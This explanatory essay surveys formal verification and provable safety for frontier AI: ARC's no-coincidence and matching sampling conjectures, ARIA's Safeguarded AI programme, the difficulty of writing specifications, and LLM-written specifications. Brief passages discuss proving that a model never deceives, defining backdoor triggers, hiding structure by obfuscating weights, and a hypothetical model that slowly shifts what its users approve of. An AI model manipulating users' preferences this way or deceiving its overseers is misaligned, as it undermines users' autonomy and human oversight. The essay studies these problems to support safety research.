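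The conjecture avoids this consequence by allowing V to make mistakes. V has to reject only 99% of random circuits, and circuits built from formulas in this way are an extremely small fraction of those. V could therefore accept every circuit built this way, even when the formula is satisfiable, and still meet both conditions.

That tolerance makes V much less useful for certifying safety. ARC describes circuits that leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. About 37% of these would have property P by chance. V has to accept that 37%, and if nothing else distinguishes them from the other 63%, it has to accept those too. The 99% figure is also for random circuits, and a frontier model isn't one. Training, or a dishonest developer, may have produced a model on which V is wrong.

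*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. In this version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when very wide networks with random weights meet that condition. ReLU networks don't meet it, because their outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from the output of every ReLU fixes this by making the average output of each ReLU zero. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

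### Where this research stands

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 but, according to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, had not worked on it directly for some time when it published that post.

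ARC now concentrates on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has a short explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator be at least as accurate as random sampling, on average over a range of questions, with the same amount of computing. ARC also hopes that an algorithm can find the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. Producing a safety estimate would then roughly double the computing needed for training.

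The principle holds in some simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that clearly beats sampling for wide feedforward networks with random, untrained weights. Trained networks are harder. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes experiments where methods that use a network's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

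ARC also made a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than random sampling. The squared error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of its squared errors grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The conjecture was that the same sum for the mechanistic estimator stays finite. This would have given ARC a formal target that AI systems could search for without a definition of "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that such estimators exist for several problems, including estimating the share of settings that satisfy a random formula. But an OpenAI model then disproved a closely related version, and ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the original conjecture is very likely false too, but that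 the matching sampling principle survives.

Deliberate concealment is a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished model could explain it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) therefore proposes recording structure as training adds it to the weights. ARC acknowledges there that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using such structure to improve an estimate. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

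## Is the harder problem saying what should be proved?

Written proofs, interactive proofs and estimates of failure rates all need a specification. We have assumed that one exists for the chatbot that must never give dangerous help. Suppose a developer had a free, instant and always correct verifier that supplied a counterexample whenever a model violated its specification. The hardness theorems would no longer matter to this developer, but which safety claims about a frontier model could the developer specify and submit to the verifier?

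### Four claims for a perfect verifier

The easiest claim to specify is that the software running the model never crashes. It requires a definition of a crash, such as reading memory that belongs to another program, and a mathematical model of the processor. Claude's no-crash proofs for open-source libraries used both. But even a processor takes effort to model. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), notes that the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically described only in prose documents hundreds of pages long. Ambiguities in these documents surface when two implementations disagree.

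The developer could also submit the claim that the model never outputs a password from a fixed list of, say, 10,000 stolen ones. A short program can check whether a reply contains one. The verifier would probably reject the model at once, because a user can type a listed password and ask the model to repeat it. If the developer exempts passwords that appear in the prompt, the next counterexample may be a prompt that spells one backwards and asks the model to reverse it.

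These counterexamples show where the specification is too strict, but nothing shows where it is too weak. If the model writes a password with a hyphen after each letter, the reply contains nothing on the list, so the verifier accepts it and the developer never finds out about the leak.

The claim that a model never helps anyone make a pathogen needs a definition of help. The developer could define it with an AI classifier that labels replies as dangerous or harmless. Suppose the classifier misses one dangerous reply in 1,000, and the developer retrains the model until the verifier finds no reply that the classifier would flag. Any dangerous replies the model can still give are then ones the classifier misses, and there may be a great many of them.

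Alternatively, the specification could refer to consequences. It might require that no reply raise the probability of someone making a dangerous pathogen by more than one in a billion, compared with giving no reply. Nora Ammann mentions specifications of this general form in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of the ARIA programme she directs. The developer then has to supply a model of the world that covers biology, what readers already know and what equipment they own. Some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. In an example from *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction.

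On a common definition, a model deceives people when it tries to make them believe something it doesn't believe itself. Proving that a model never does this requires a way to tell what it believes and what it is trying to do. Suppose a researcher writes a program that reads the model's internal activity and is meant to score how strongly the model believes a statement. A perfect verifier could prove that the model never asserts anything with a score below one half. But if the program actually measures whether most people would believe the statement, the developer has only proved that the model repeats popular opinion. No one has a general method for reading beliefs or aims from a model's weights that is reliable enough for a proof.

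### The world outside the proof

A proof is about symbols, so it covers the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain faults in its landing software. That guarantee did not cover the wind, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

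Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus can affect it for years. A simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

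Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that DNA-synthesis machines should carry safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, and estimates that it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. He thinks adding a world model wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to show that the model is accurate. He would rather researchers list specific threats and examine why each would or wouldn't occur.

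Supporters of provable safety, including Omohundro, reply that physicists already have equations that cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on experiments. They add that developers can design systems to be provably safe. Omohundro's main aim is to protect infrastructure from attack, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro also gave a narrower example, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requires only comparing sequences with a list, not simulating a human body, but it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list.

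The reply about physics is the weakest of these. No one can calculate from the basic equations alone how a virus will affect a patient, or even every detail of how water freezes. Engineers use approximations they've checked against measurements and add safety margins for effects they can't calculate.

The reply about infrastructure is much better, but it covers only part of what people fear from AI. It concerns proving that a program resists attack, while fears about frontier models are mostly about the harm they could do to others. Suppose a program sends ordinary queries to database servers across the internet, and one particular sequence of queries triggers an unknown bug in an old version of the server software. To prove that the program never causes such damage, its developer would need a model of every server it might contact, whereas proving that nobody can break into the program mainly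 requires the program itself and a model of the computer it runs on.

### Targets that people dispute or that move

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes are acceptable. Großmann separates three difficulties: choosing a target, finding out what it implies in practice, and keeping up with it as it changes.

Choosing can fail even when everyone's preferences are known. Großmann cites work by Peter Eckersley, who applied results from the theory of voting to AI objectives. The oldest such result is easy to reproduce. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about how a chatbot should respond to a question about drug doses:

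- Group 1 prefers a plain answer to an answer with a warning, and a warning to a refusal.
- Group 2 prefers a warning to a refusal, and a refusal to a plain answer.
- Group 3 prefers a refusal to a plain answer, and a plain answer to a warning.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer a plain answer to a warning, two thirds prefer a warning to a refusal, and two thirds prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whichever of the three a model gives, a majority would prefer a different one, so no model can satisfy a specification that requires a response no majority would exchange for another.

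Narrower targets also involve judgement. Großmann describes a 2016 method for removing bias from the numerical representations that language software uses for words. The method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide that the first association was a harmful stereotype and that the second was part of the word's meaning.

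The AI system itself can also shift the target, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Suppose the specification is that users will still approve of the model's advice a year later. A model could satisfy it by giving good advice or by gradually changing what its users approve of, and the perfect verifier would certify the model in either case.

One response, which Großmann attributes to Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of searching for the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that people then have to define a fair process. This is difficult, but legislatures and courts routinely manage without a definition that satisfies everyone. Disagreement about values also matters less for the worst harms, since hardly anyone wants chatbots to help with pathogens. Großmann answers that people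 can't identify every catastrophic risk in advance, which is again a problem about knowing the world.

### Conservative specifications

In their paper on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and his co-authors say that a specification doesn't have to capture human values in full. It can be conservative, forbidding everything harmful along with some harmless things. The world model can be conservative too, by including every possibility that scientists can't rule out.

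For example, suppose an insulin pump treats a patient whose blood sugar is 10 units and must not fall below 4. Doctors know only that each dose will lower it by between 1 and 3. A conservative specification allows at most two doses, because even the strongest response then leaves the level at 4. A verifier can check this with simple arithmetic, and the guarantee holds for every response in the range. But the limit can make the treatment less effective. If each dose lowers the level by only 1, two doses leave the patient at 8, even though six would have been safe.

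A laboratory could also combine several such specifications. It could keep its AI system off the internet, screen every DNA order against a list of pathogens, and require a person to approve each shipment. People can write down a specification for each of these safeguards. Together the safeguards block many routes to harm, but proving that each one meets its specification doesn't prove that there are no other routes.

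The same strategy is a research goal in ARIA's *Funded projects*. Mathematicians and computer scientists are to develop languages that can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of systems and safety requirements, so that the formal description includes everything the real system might do.

The strategy works well when a safe bound exists and leaves the system enough room to be useful. A bound that excluded every text that might help someone make a pathogen would stop a chatbot from teaching much of an ordinary microbiology course. Großmann gives an example from computer security that is even harder to bound. A model that must never attack software is asked to write a secure chat application. It notices an unknown flaw in a popular cryptographic library and avoids the affected function. The odd workaround in its code could lead a reader to the flaw. A specification conservative enough to prevent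 this would have to forbid unusual code.

### What ARIA's programme has found

ARIA has been trying to put the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal into practice since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to show that AI could run physical systems such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees.

The plan has changed a lot. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would no longer build specialised AI, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA later cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified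 safeguards.

Neither explanation includes the difficulty of writing specifications, so the changes aren't direct evidence that this difficulty made the original plan fail. But the programme has moved to a field where specifications are easier to write. ARIA describes the ways to attack a system by sending it data as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". This category excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA cites estimates that attacks within its definition account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

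Earlier work on physical systems gives some idea of the effort involved. According to ARIA, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then built mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses for AI. A supply chain is simpler than the society in which people use a chatbot.

ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices, so the proofs will concern ordinary software and hardware more than the behaviour of a frontier model. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and proving a component, then an independent team spends a week attacking it. ARIA explains that proved software still needs to be attacked because the specification may be incomplete and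 the list of threats may omit real ones. Ammann (2026) writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

### Bugs in software that had been proved correct

The record of verified software supports this caution. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and found 16 bugs, although all three systems had machine-checked proofs of correctness.

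| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | One did not require each request to take effect exactly once, which matters when the network duplicates a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | Programmers assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and the server crashed when one didn't |
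| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found none, though such errors are common in mature unverified systems. The proofs therefore worked as intended. Every bug the team did find came from something the proofs took for granted, and most arose because the surrounding code did not behave as the verified code assumed.

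Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result is partly encouraging because the faulty parts usually had only a few hundred lines, which people can inspect and test. The researchers' testing tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But the assumptions behind a claim about pathogens or deception would fill far more than a few hundred lines, and many would concern people and biology, which no such tool can test.

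### Specifications written by AI

If AI systems can write proofs, perhaps they can write specifications too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 short C programs, 903 of which were wrong. For each program, three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, received the code and a plain-English description of what it should do. They had to write a formal specification, which a verifier then compared with the program.

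Take a program that should count the days with a temperature above zero but also counts days at exactly zero. Wang and colleagues sort the specifications for such incorrect programs into four main types, which here might look like this:

| Type | The specification requires that the result is | Does the faulty program pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the number of days above zero | No |
| Wrong | the number of days above one degree | No |
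| Weak | between zero and the total number of days | Yes |
| Misled | the number of days at or above zero | Yes |

The models sometimes wrote weak or misguided specifications, so incorrect programs passed. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also had a language model reason about the program in ordinary language, without producing a proof, and this method was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement. A valid proof can therefore be worse evidence than an informal judgement if the same AI system wrote the specification and nobody checked it.

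Tests in other fields have found similar errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports that language models turned questions about data into formal specifications that matched the intended meaning in 637 of 1,215 cases. The errors were easy to locate, though, because each was a wrong value for a named property. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), language models turned food-safety law into software requirements, which is close to what a developer would have to do with a law against dangerous help. Reviewers noticed that the models sometimes left out necessary details or added assumptions not in the law.

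Specifications can be useful without being complete. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an early experiment in which specifications generated by language models caught one in eight real bugs in large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. That helps programmers, but for a safety proof, the bugs the specifications didn't catch matter more.

Models have probably improved since some of these tests, and people make the same mistakes. But even a better model can't write a specification that matches what a company intends if the company hasn't decided what it intends. For example, if a company has not decided whether its chatbot may explain how vaccines weaken a virus, the model writing the specification has to make that decision.

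### Easy to state, hard to prove

Some properties are easy to specify but still hard to prove. Robustness can be stated in one line, yet researchers have come close to proving it only for language models about as small as GPT-2. Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that specifications can capture the real world, also thinks a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof may not apply to the model people run if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers.

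Some easily stated claims matter more for safety than robustness to tiny changes does. For example, developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, and they would like to know that whenever the original begins its reply with a standard refusal, the compressed version does too. Stating this claim requires no theory of harm, because it only compares two models. A perfect verifier could immediately determine whether it is true, but nobody can prove it today for a frontier model.

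The absence of backdoors in an image classifier is also easy to define and hard to check. For a chatbot, it is hard to define as well. A backdoor's trigger forces the same output whatever else the input contains, but so does the harmless instruction "Reply OK to whatever follows". A useful definition would have to distinguish backdoor triggers from instructions that the model should follow.

For robustness and comparisons between models, the first obstacle is computation, so better algorithms would help a developer right away. Claims about pathogens and deception face the problem of specification first, and better algorithms would help with them only after someone had written an adequate specification.

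### How the two obstacles interact

Richer specifications are usually harder to check. For example, allowing a specification to refer to individual bits raises the complexity of verifying ReLU networks to PSPACE. If the specification relies on a world model with n random bits, finding the exact probability that a single reply causes harm means counting the harmful outcomes among 2ⁿ possibilities, which is #P-complete in general. The safety claim must also hold for every prompt.

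A detailed world model also makes testing slower. If simulating the consequences of one reply takes an hour, a million tests take 114 years of computing, whereas searching a million replies for listed passwords would take seconds.

Conservative specifications can be easier both to write and to verify. For example, "the agent has no network connection" is easier to define and verify than "the agent never attacks another computer". But an agent without a connection can't book a flight or update a website. A developer can therefore often avoid both a difficult specification and a difficult proof by accepting a less useful system.

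So far, AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs much faster than it has made specifications reliable. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models given only a specification produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. The benchmark did not test whether the models could write the specifications themselves. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit.

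Disagreements and changes over what to prove also increase the computing required. Each time people revise what they want from a model, the developer needs a new proof, even if the model is unchanged. This would take no effort with a perfect verifier, but with real ones, a specification that changes every few months could be out of date before anyone finishes proving that the model meets it.
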